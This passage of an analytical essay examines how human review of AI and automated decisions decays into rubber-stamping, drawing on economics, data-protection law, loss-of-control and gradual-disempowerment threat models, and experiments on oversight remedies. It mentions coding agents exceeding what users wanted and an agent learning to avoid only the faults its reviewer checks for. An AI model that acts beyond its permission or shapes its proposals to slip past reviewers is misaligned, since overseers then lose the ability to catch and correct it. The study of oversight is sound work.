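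In August, Anthropic made its own version, auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It reported that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study of testers. In an earlier, more cautious engineering post, Anthropic reported that the reviewing model let through 17 percent of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". Both statements can be true, because few users seem to be that careful.

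Sotala and Yampolskiy had treated the problem of owners freeing an AI as separate from that of reviewers no longer checking it. With coding agents, lapses in checking helped lead owners to free the AI. Users who were tired of approving actions looked for ways around the prompts, and the companies cited this when they had a machine make the approval decisions instead.

A user who chooses such a setting at least knows that she isn't checking each action, so she is less likely to believe that her approvals protect her. The choice is less deliberate when the setting is a default. Claude Code users who had never picked a permission mode got a notice, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. Some of them probably gave the notice as little thought as they had given the permission prompts.

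## When an approval no longer decides anything

Users who switch off permission prompts openly give up approval, but the early writers on AI risk expected authority to pass to machines even while people still approved every decision. Economists have described how this happens between people. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority from "real", or effective, authority. They observed that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

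### A reviewer with good reasons not to look

Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects and proposes one. When a person approves an AI's outputs, the reviewer is the principal and the AI is the agent. The model uses five quantities:

- *B* is what the principal gains from the project she would choose if she knew what every project was worth.
- *E* is her effort, measured as the chance that she finds out what the projects are worth. Otherwise she learns nothing.
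- *e* is the agent's chance of finding out.
- *α* measures how far the agent's aims agree with hers. The agent's favourite project brings her *α* × *B* on average, so at *α* = 1 it serves her as well as her own choice would.
- *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort, which rises faster the more she makes.

If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

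*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B* − *g*(*E*)

Becoming informed gives her *B* instead of the *e* × *α* × *B* that she could expect from approving whatever arrives. She adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when

(1 − *αe*) × *B* = *g*′(*E*)

Here *g*′(*E*) is the disutility of a little extra effort. Let *B* = 1, *α* = 1 and *g*(*E*) = *E*²/2, so that *g*′(*E*) = *E* and her best effort is 1 − *e*. When the agent is informed half the time, she is too. When the agent is informed 95 percent of the time, her effort drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and 19 times in 20 she has no view of her own. Nobody has given the agent any authority, and she can still overrule it. Her payoff has also risen, from about 0.63 to 0.95.

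The early writers' conclusion therefore holds in the model even without bias, fatigue or fear of blame. The loss of control also looks worthwhile in the model, and it is as long as *α* really is 1.

In this version, both sides investigate at the same time, whereas a person who approves an AI's outputs usually sees the proposal first. Aghion and Tirole note that if the principal investigates only after a proposal arrives, her effort no longer depends on *e*. The condition becomes (1 − *α*) × *B* = *g*′(*E*), and with the same numbers her effort is 1 − *α*. She checks less when she trusts the agent's proposals more, but not when the agent finds more projects. At *α* = 0.9 she is informed about one proposal in ten, and at *α* = 1 she never investigates.

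In the original model, *α* covers only differences in aims, because an informed agent makes no mistakes. For an AI, *α* has to cover mistakes too. A reviewer who accepts an AI's proposal loses value if the AI has different aims or is wrong, and she may not be able to tell which has happened.

A deadline, like trust, can lead the principal to approve a project without investigating it. In another version of the model, a project earns money only until a rival replaces it, and the principal can delay it while she investigates. Suppose *α* is 0.9 and each hour of investigation gives her roughly a 10 percent chance of learning the truth. Ignoring interest, she should approve at once unless the project will stay useful for more than 90 hours. If *α* is only 0.5, the threshold is ten hours.

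One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for light supervision does not carry over to AI. A human subordinate works harder at finding projects if he expects to get his way, so they conclude that a firm does best to keep its bosses somewhat overloaded, which commits them to interfering less. An AI agent's developers largely determine how hard it searches, so a company has less to gain from leaving it alone than from leaving a human subordinate alone.

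### When she trusts it too much

The principal in the model knows *α*, but a reviewer has to estimate it. Suppose the agent is informed 95 percent of the time, and the reviewer believes *α* is 1 when it is really 0.5. In the first version of the model, she chooses an effort of 0.05, although 0.525 would be best. She expects a payoff of 0.95 but gets 0.50. With the right estimate, she would have got 0.61.

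With these costs, the loss from a wrong estimate is *e*² × (*α̂* − *α*)² / 2, where *α̂* is her estimate of *α*. Because *e* is squared, the same misjudgement causes more than three times as much loss with this agent as with one that is informed half the time. Misplaced trust does more damage with a more capable agent because such an agent more often has something to propose.

She might not notice the problem from her records. In Aghion and Tirole's simplest case, one project is worth *B* to her, another is worth nothing, and *α* is the chance that the agent prefers the same project she does. Out of 1,000 decisions, the agent makes 950 proposals, and 475 of them are the wrong project for her. She catches about 24 and approves the other 451. Her override rate is 2.5 percent, but a careful reviewer of an excellent system could just as easily have the same rate.

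She could discover the problem by keeping a separate tally of the 48 or so proposals that she knew enough to judge. Half of them were wrong, and she would notice within a couple of dozen cases. Overconfidence of this size can last only if she doesn't keep such a tally, if the agent's bad proposals look good even after she investigates, or if she never investigates. When she sees the proposal first and believes that *α* is exactly 1, she never investigates, so she can't discover her mistake from her own work.

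### Three hard cases

In the model, the principal knows either everything or nothing, so it is easy to tell who has effective authority. Real reviewers know some things but not everything, and some plausible definitions of de facto autonomy give the wrong result for them.

A reviewer might investigate every proposal, find each one sound and approve them all. She would have stopped a bad proposal, but because removing her would change no outcome, a definition based only on outcomes implies that the system decides everything. Aghion and Tirole would say she holds both formal and real authority, since she is informed and gets the project she prefers, even though the agent suggested it. The sniper-robot test, which checks whether soldiers would spare anyone the robot would shoot, therefore has to include targets the robot has not yet marked.

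Whether a reviewer would stop a bad proposal depends on how bad it is and in what way. The economist Herbert Simon, whose 1951 definition Aghion and Tirole quote, wrote that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does. He also wrote that workers generally allow this only within an "area of acceptance". A reviewer may have a similar area of acceptance for an AI's proposals, which would explain why someone who approves a slightly wrong drug dose might still reject a proposal to poison the patients. If so, the AI has de facto autonomy only within that area.

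On this view, the early writers predicted both that reviewers would stop examining ordinary proposals and that they would come to accept stranger and more serious ones. These predictions are easy to confuse. The testers who approved a planted dangerous command show that inattention can let a serious proposal through. To find out whether people knowingly accept more as their trust grows, researchers would have to plant proposals of increasing severity, make sure the reviewers had read them, and repeat the exercise over months.

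A veto can also work without anyone using it. If a head of government never rejects a minister's plan, the reason may be that ministers don't send her plans she would reject. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting overrulings must correct for this kind of self-censorship. An AI that has learned what its user refuses could behave the same way, and the user would then have considerable control even if she never overrode it.

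Review deters an agent only from faults the reviewer is likely to notice. Suppose the agent gains one unit if a proposal she would dislike gets through and loses *p* units if she catches it. If *E* is the probability that she catches it, the agent holds back when *E* × *p* is greater than 1 − *E*. If she catches half of such proposals, any penalty above one unit is enough. If she catches 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed 19 units. An agent that knows which faults she looks for may also learn to avoid only those, which would make its proposals harder to fault but no better.

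The remaining case is a reviewer who could refuse but never looks. Unlike the clerk whose manager forbids overrides, she can start checking again at any time. She therefore still controls whether the system keeps its role, even though it makes each decision in that role. How much this control matters depends on whether anything would prompt her to step in. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory had the same power, but it didn't help him because he learned of the problem six months late.

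### What the law counts as a human decision

Legislators have faced the same cases, because many laws treat a machine's decision about a person differently from a human's. In 1978, France barred courts from assessing someone's behaviour solely by automated processing, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, now gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

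If a signature were enough to make a decision human, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve whatever its software decided. European regulators therefore said in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, Rijo reports. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted the factors in her score, and it argued that its clients made the decisions.

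In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. They also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the credit agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally lacks the information to do so.

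The court found that the decision was made earlier in the chain, not by the party with the formal right to make it. Aghion and Tirole had described a similar idea among legal specialists, who wanted the liability of a parent company or creditor to depend partly on how much real authority it had. But the finding about banks has the same weakness as a low override rate. A loan officer who investigated every low score and nearly always agreed with it would produce the same pattern of refusals as one who simply followed the scores. According to a 2023 comment on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional-law site, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only advice at another.

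Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since February 2026, UK organisations may take significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the country's data-protection regulator, the ICO, set out draft criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's limits, and consider the relevant data.

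By these criteria, a reviewer makes human decisions if she assesses each case, even if she always agrees. Full authority to refuse, or a veto she never uses, is not enough without that assessment.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on companies that used automated scores to sort job applicants. Most thought the scores only supported their managers' decisions, but the regulator saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers. In its case study, a manager trained to review every candidate reads the "green" applications, reads some of the "amber" ones and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so a manager who makes real decisions about high scorers can still rubber-stamp the rejection of low scorers.

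The ICO's criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not sufficient. This is stricter than effective control of a system requires. A manager who fully reviewed one red candidate in twenty at random could discover that the scores were unfair and stop using them, which would give her real power over the system. But her reviews would do nothing for the 19 candidates whose files she never opened. Data-protection law is meant to protect each of them, whereas writers on AI risk were asking whether anyone could still stop the system.

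For the same reason, designing a system does not count as human involvement under the ICO's draft. Ministry officials in Warsaw largely determined what happened to Polish jobseekers by writing the points table, but never considered any particular jobseeker. A system can therefore fail the ICO's test even when people firmly control it.

Regulators find it easier to act when no human approves a decision. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, citing a complete absence of human intervention, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from its French counterpart, the CNIL. Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext. If an employee had clicked to approve each deactivation, the authority would have had to show that the clicks were not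 real human intervention.

The rules are still changing. Member states' first compromise draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, left out a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. In Britain, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

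### Control without approval

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard that does not depend on anyone approving individual decisions. Their 2018 paper *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* sets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

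Both conditions can fail even with a person in the loop. The Polish points table had no entry for homelessness, so it could not respond to one of the best reasons for treating a jobseeker differently. Tracing would fail too if the clerk did not understand the scoring and the officials who wrote it took no responsibility for individual results. An autonomous braking system, by contrast, could meet both conditions even though nobody approves each stop.

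This standard separates two worries that the phrase "rubber stamp" combines. A careless reviewer does little harm if the system reliably tracks human reasons and its makers understand it and answer for it. If the system does not track those reasons, a reviewer can compensate only by catching its mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the work of designers as part of human control, which British data-protection law does not. Their approach seems better for questions about catastrophe, because a well-designed limit on what a machine can do may protect more people than an inattentive reviewer would.

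It is hard to know whether a system meets the tracking condition. People judge this mostly from the system's past behavior, and a good record led the reviewer in the model to overestimate *α*. Tracing is also harder with modern AI than with a points table, because a developer who is willing to answer for a model may still be unable to explain why it proposed a particular plan.

### From lost control to catastrophe

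An AI could have effective authority over a library's book orders without endangering anyone. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt). The mildest grade, "deviation", is harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Nearly all the rubber-stamping documented so far would fall in the lowest grade or outside the scale, because courts, journalists or managers could stop it.

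An approval can move from a formality to the higher grades only if the advice is harmful. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model it never is, because the agent's favourite project, even if poor for the principal, is at least as good for her as doing nothing. She can therefore approve it blindly. Suppose instead that 9,999 proposals in 10,000 gain one unit each and the other loses 100,000. The average proposal then loses about nine units, so a reviewer who can't tell them apart should refuse them all. But after 5,000 proposals she still has a 61 percent chance of having seen only good ones.

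Such a proposal could come from an AI with misaligned aims, but Stix and colleagues also allow for "pure malfunctions", failures that have nothing to do with the AI's goals. They call a society vulnerable once AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They expect society to reach that state unless it manages the pressures towards it, and they doubt that anyone could then rule out a malfunction for good, even with alignment solved. Their report gives no probabilities, so their argument is about what could happen over a long period and gives little idea of how soon.

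The risk depends on what the approver can do. Organisations usually limit an AI by listing its permissions, but if a person approves whatever it proposes, it can in effect use that person's permissions too. An AI adviser with no access to a bank's payment system can move money through a treasurer who never refuses. A security review that covers only the AI's own permissions would miss this risk.

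Errors that many users share can turn a local failure into a general one. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use AI advisers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in any year. If the advisers fail independently, about one hospital a year gets into trouble, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals use one model with a single flaw, then on average they all fail together in one year out of 1,000 and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures is the same, but when the shared model fails, no hospital is left to take the patients.

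Sharing a model also gives more people a chance to notice its flaw. If 1 reviewer in 100 would spot it, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 spots it is above 99.99 percent. That reviewer can then warn the rest. This protects well against harm that builds up over weeks, but poorly if every hospital acts within the same hour or if the flaw produces answers that look well supported to everybody.

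The last requirement is that people cannot undo the damage. Aghion and Tirole analyse an arrangement in which the agent starts projects without permission and the principal can stop them later at a cost. The principal intervenes only when the loss from letting a project run exceeds the cost of stopping it. If replacing an AI system would cost a company $10 million, it will rationally tolerate mistakes that cost it $9 million. The cost of stopping tends to grow as staff who could do the work leave. In the extreme case, described in the passage Joy quoted, people keep the machines on because they could not survive without them.

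### Whether anyone outside could step in

People outside the office that approved a harmful and hard-to-reverse decision can still resist it. The early writers mostly assumed they wouldn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a reason outside correction might fail across a whole society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work and thought. As AI replaces both, that need weakens. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

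Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any AI seizing power or coordinating with others. Companies and governments that keep slower humans in charge lose ground to those that don't, so decision-makers face pressure to reduce human involvement even if they would prefer to keep it. Failures also spread between institutions, because companies can use economic power to influence the laws that might have restrained them. The researchers conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that the loss of control could be permanent and even lead to extinction.

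If they are right, approvals that are each reasonable for the office giving them could together cause a catastrophe, even if no single proposal is disastrous. The argument does not require a deceptive or malfunctioning adviser, but it makes a much larger assumption, that competition will weaken voters, courts, owners and regulators at about the same time.

The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded, because he expected many competing AI systems with human owners and saw no good argument that the AIs would collude against people. He thought checks and balances were more likely to last. His point about collusion does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not rely on it. His point about ownership is stronger, since owners who are losing money or freedom have both a motive and a legal right to intervene. But ownership is formal authority, which the shareholders in Aghion and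 Tirole's example also have. Whether owners keep effective authority depends on whether they can still tell when their AI is working against their interests.

Another objection is that AI could also improve oversight. A citizen with a trustworthy adviser might understand a budget or a merger better than any voter does now, and could see disempowerment coming in time to vote against it. This is plausible, though she would again face the problem of estimating *α*, this time with her own adviser. The speed of the change also matters, because institutions that can correct a bad scoring program over five years, as Poland's did, may not be able to do so in five months.

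Kulveit and colleagues offer several partial remedies but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. One remedy they suggest is regulation requiring human oversight of key decisions. If the overseers behaved like the hiring managers the ICO studied, machines would still make most of those decisions under such a law, and official records would attribute them to humans.

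## Whether human review can be kept real

Much of the evidence for decay comes from badly designed oversight. Polish clerks had to justify only their disagreements with the system, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and coding agents showed their users raw commands on a single line. A defender of human review could argue that decay is a design failure, and that an organisation willing to pay for better design could prevent it.

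Mitchell and colleagues take roughly this view of AI agents. They list more than twenty remedies, including enforced breaks and planted errors, and recommend using several together. They do not estimate how much each remedy would help, though experiments give some idea for a few of them.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who has to record her own judgement first cannot simply adopt the machine's. If the two differ, she has to decide what to do about it. Psychologists call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision.

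Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Results for the three steps did not differ reliably, so the researchers pooled them, and the pooled result does not isolate the effect of deciding first.

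The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient. The middle row is an estimate worked out from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI right (estimate)** | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| **All questions** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers and cut agreement with its wrong choice from 64 to 48 percent. But people who went through these steps still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

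Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected a little more good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets the experiment this way too. The estimated five-point loss from rejecting good advice could be chance. If it is real, a forcing step raises average accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, the argument for forcing would depend on how much harm those errors do.

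People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got both the ingredient and its substitute right 11 percent of the time with a forcing step, compared with 2 percent without. For everyone else, the figures were 6 percent with the step and 3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

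Experts doing familiar work showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of 40 dogs and said which of 33 possible findings each dog had. Some saw the AI's answers from the start, while others saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Where the correct diagnosis was clearest, radiologists who decided first were right on 66 percent of the findings the AI got wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. On findings the AI got right, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. Neither difference is reliable with so few radiologists.

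Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5 percent of the ones that conflicted with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they were not judging well when to follow its advice. Deciding first seems to have protected them mainly by making them ignore the AI.

Two other results are more encouraging. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer took no extra time on average. Seeing the answer first made little difference for findings critical to the animal's health, which suggests that experts look harder when more is at stake.

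The method does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites a study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. These experiments also don't show whether the effect lasts. A tired reviewer could learn to type a perfunctory answer just to see the machine's answer, much as Bainbridge's plant operators wrote down readings without noticing what they were.

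The main drawback is that the reviewer has to do the work herself. That is reasonable for an X-ray, which takes a few minutes to read, but a developer can't write a program first in order to judge an agent's version of it. An organisation could require reviewers to do this for a random sample of cases, which would keep them in practice and give an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong.

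### When explanations help

Software makers most readily offer explanations as a remedy, since a reviewer who can see the machine's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. But Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each explanation and treat its presence as a sign that the machine is competent. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, in one case even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

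Giving reviewers more detail does not reliably solve this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right in 75 percent of trials, through interfaces of varying richness. Across all the interfaces, they overrode 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. This was only slightly better than overriding at random, and it produced about two harmful overrides for every useful one. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed right advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong advice.

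Explanations can help when they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a choice made by weighing effort against benefits, much like the clerk's choice of whether to check a file. Across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A suggested route through a maze meets this condition because anyone can trace it, whereas a doctor checking a paragraph on why a patient probably has lupus has to make the diagnosis again.

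Designers can test an explanation by asking whether it saves the reviewer a search. Pointing to the exact sentence in a contract or line in a log does, while restating the conclusion at greater length gives her more to read and may make her more confident. Even a precise citation can fail if she misjudges what the source supports, as the dermatologists using CORA did.

### Planted errors

Airports already test whether screeners are paying attention. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener whether she caught them. Managers can see how many of the inserted threats she catches. She also sees threats more often, which gives her more reason to expect one.

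The same could be done with AI outputs. Testers need roughly 100 errors to estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. The clerk who handles thirty files a day, one in 1,000 of them wrong, would take 13 years to see that many, and nobody would know about the ones she missed. If her employer plants one error in every 50 files, it can make the estimate in about eight months, with 2 percent more work.

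Planting errors also changes the reviewer's incentives. A check costs her $5 and catches 80 percent of errors, so with one planted error in every 50 files, checking is worthwhile once missing one costs her a little over $300, perhaps through a lost bonus or an unpleasant meeting. The real error rate then matters little to her decision, which removes the main reason for checking to fall as the system improves.

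Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed planted error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that employers could turn this monitoring into surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. A reviewer who recognises the style of the planted errors could catch all of them and still miss the real ones. The employer also needs a reliable way to cancel whatever the reviewer approves by mistake, or the test will cause harm.

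Planted errors may be the most promising remedy here, because they measure the quality of review directly and would show whether the other remedies work, though they can only resemble failures that somebody has already imagined. There is still no evidence that they keep reviewers of AI alert over months. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, but each tester saw only one, so the test couldn't show whether practice would have helped.

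### Fewer approvals and more reviewers

When reviewers' attention is scarce, an organisation can design oversight to require less of it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent may act freely, automating checks that need no judgement, and having people review whole units of work instead of single steps.

Asking less often has a further advantage if a larger share of the remaining requests contain errors. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who reads them all and misses 30 percent of the errors, as the radiologists in the breast-screening clinic did, will stop seven. If a filter instead sends her 100 outputs that include eight of the errors, she must catch 88 percent of those to stop seven. The radiologists achieved that rate when half the images showed cancer. She probably won't do quite as well when only 8 percent of the outputs are wrong,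 so she may stop slightly fewer errors than before, but she will read a tenth as many outputs.

A system can also be designed to refer uncertain cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. In some tasks, people limited to these sets made more accurate decisions than people choosing freely.

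At 95 percent probability, up to 50 sets in 1,000 will on average leave out the right answer. A person who must choose from the set cannot correct those cases, and when the set holds a single wrong answer, nobody reviews it. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the system. The method therefore directs attention to the machine's uncertain answers, while the early writers worried most about confident answers in unfamiliar situations.

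The simplest remedy may be to add a second reviewer, who helps more when the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If each catches half of the errors and they fail independently, together they catch three-quarters. If half of the errors are obvious and no reviewer would notice the rest, the second reviewer adds nothing. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals, though the co-pilots had other work to do. A second reviewer is most likely to help if she cannot see the first reviewer's decision and uses different evidence.

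Remedies can also interfere with one another. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start wanted a colleague's opinion on 11 percent of the findings they had identified but the AI had not. Among those who decided first, the figure was 6 percent. Making people commit to an answer may leave them less willing to question it.

Rotation and breaks address fatigue, and the case for them rests mostly on what psychologists know about attention in general. They would do little for a reviewer who is rested but afraid to disagree. Rotation can also move people away from the cases they know best. Having people regularly do the underlying work without AI may be more valuable, because it preserves the skill that review depends on. If AI doubles a worker's output, spending one day in ten without it reduces that output by about 5 percent. That is a small loss for preserving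 the skill, but a manager can end the practice without any visible effect for years.

### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this seems to be the first time an EU law has named a cognitive bias.

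Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. The bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and its causes include workload, motivation and how that organisation arranges the work, which the provider cannot control. The Act separately requires user organisations, which it calls deployers, to appoint competent overseers, but it does not require them to make those overseers aware of automation bias.

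Warning people about the bias is also a weak remedy. Teaching Skitka's students about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, describes a trial in which physicians trained in the use of AI diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received only sound ones. If the sound suggestions helped both groups equally, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 points on the faulty cases. Both groups had AI, so the gap shows the effect of its errors on physicians whose training should have prepared them, though Patel presents it as the effect of exposure to AI.

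Enforcement would be difficult even if awareness worked. Laux and Ruschemeier note that proving automation bias often requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and in many cases nobody knows. They propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI. Such standards could, for example, require providers to test how many planted errors overseers catch, which would be much easier to verify than awareness.

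Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. But the text, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, lets EU or national law waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

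None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted one in a regulation that was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, in fields such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys (Garrigues, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

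Even then, the duties will apply only to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated would make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. A developer who approves a coding agent's commands will usually fall outside Article 14.

### Green's case against oversight rules

According to Green, better rules of this kind might still do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of public algorithms. He found that most research contradicts their assumption that people can do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies do harm because the promise of a human check reassures the public about tools that governments should not be using.

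One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, when passing sentence. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany each score and said the score must not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it must not change any.

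Another example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green concludes that no human oversight could make its use appropriate. If accuracy were the only concern, this would go too far, because a lead that is right one time in 25 can help a detective who treats it only as a lead. But Green also objects to the surveillance itself, and more careful detective work would not address that objection.

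Green would move the main check earlier, to before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to show in writing that using the algorithm is appropriate. Green would rule out some uses. Whether the others are appropriate would depend on how reliable the algorithm has proved and how much individual judgement the decision needs. A reliable algorithm could mostly decide routine matters alone, and an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In cases between these two, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it improved their decisions.

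If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to test that oversight, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then review the report and could refuse approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

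In a partial reply, Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence on oversight is mixed, but point to cases where operators caught a system's errors and to growing knowledge of what helps them do so. Green also mentions that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's mistakes, and calls it an open question whether better design would improve oversight. They disagree less about the facts than about the burden of proof. Green wants proof that oversight works before anyone relies on it, while Sterz and colleagues want to establish what would make it work.

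An overseer must meet all four of their conditions at once (power, knowledge, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job). If she meets each one in 90 percent of cases, and they are independent, she meets all four in only about 66 percent. She needs every condition, so no single remedy is enough. Forcing steps and breaks help with attention, and good explanations help with knowledge, but none of them helps a clerk whose manager forbids overrides. Incentives matter too, and the most direct way to change them is to hold reviewers accountable for accuracy both when they agree and when they disagree.

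AI agents pose a harder problem for Green because they do not have a fixed task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so somebody has to assess its actions while it runs. An agency could test a bail algorithm on 10,000 past defendants, but it has no similar set of past cases for an agent that writes its own plans. Green could answer that an agency unable to test a system should keep it away from high-stakes decisions. That answer would be consistent, but it would rule out many uses that governments and companies now want.

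The approval before deployment that Green proposes could also become a formality. It would improve the conditions for review, because a council would judge one report per system instead of thousands of cases and have far more time for each. But the agency that wants the tool would write the report, and a council that had approved fifty such reports without trouble might read the next one less closely.

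Refusing an algorithm can also lead to more mistakes. Skitka's students made fewer mistakes overall with a faulty aid than without one, and a rule against every tool with unproven oversight would exclude some that help. Green's default of human decision-making relies on people whose error rates agencies have seldom measured.

### Checking by machine

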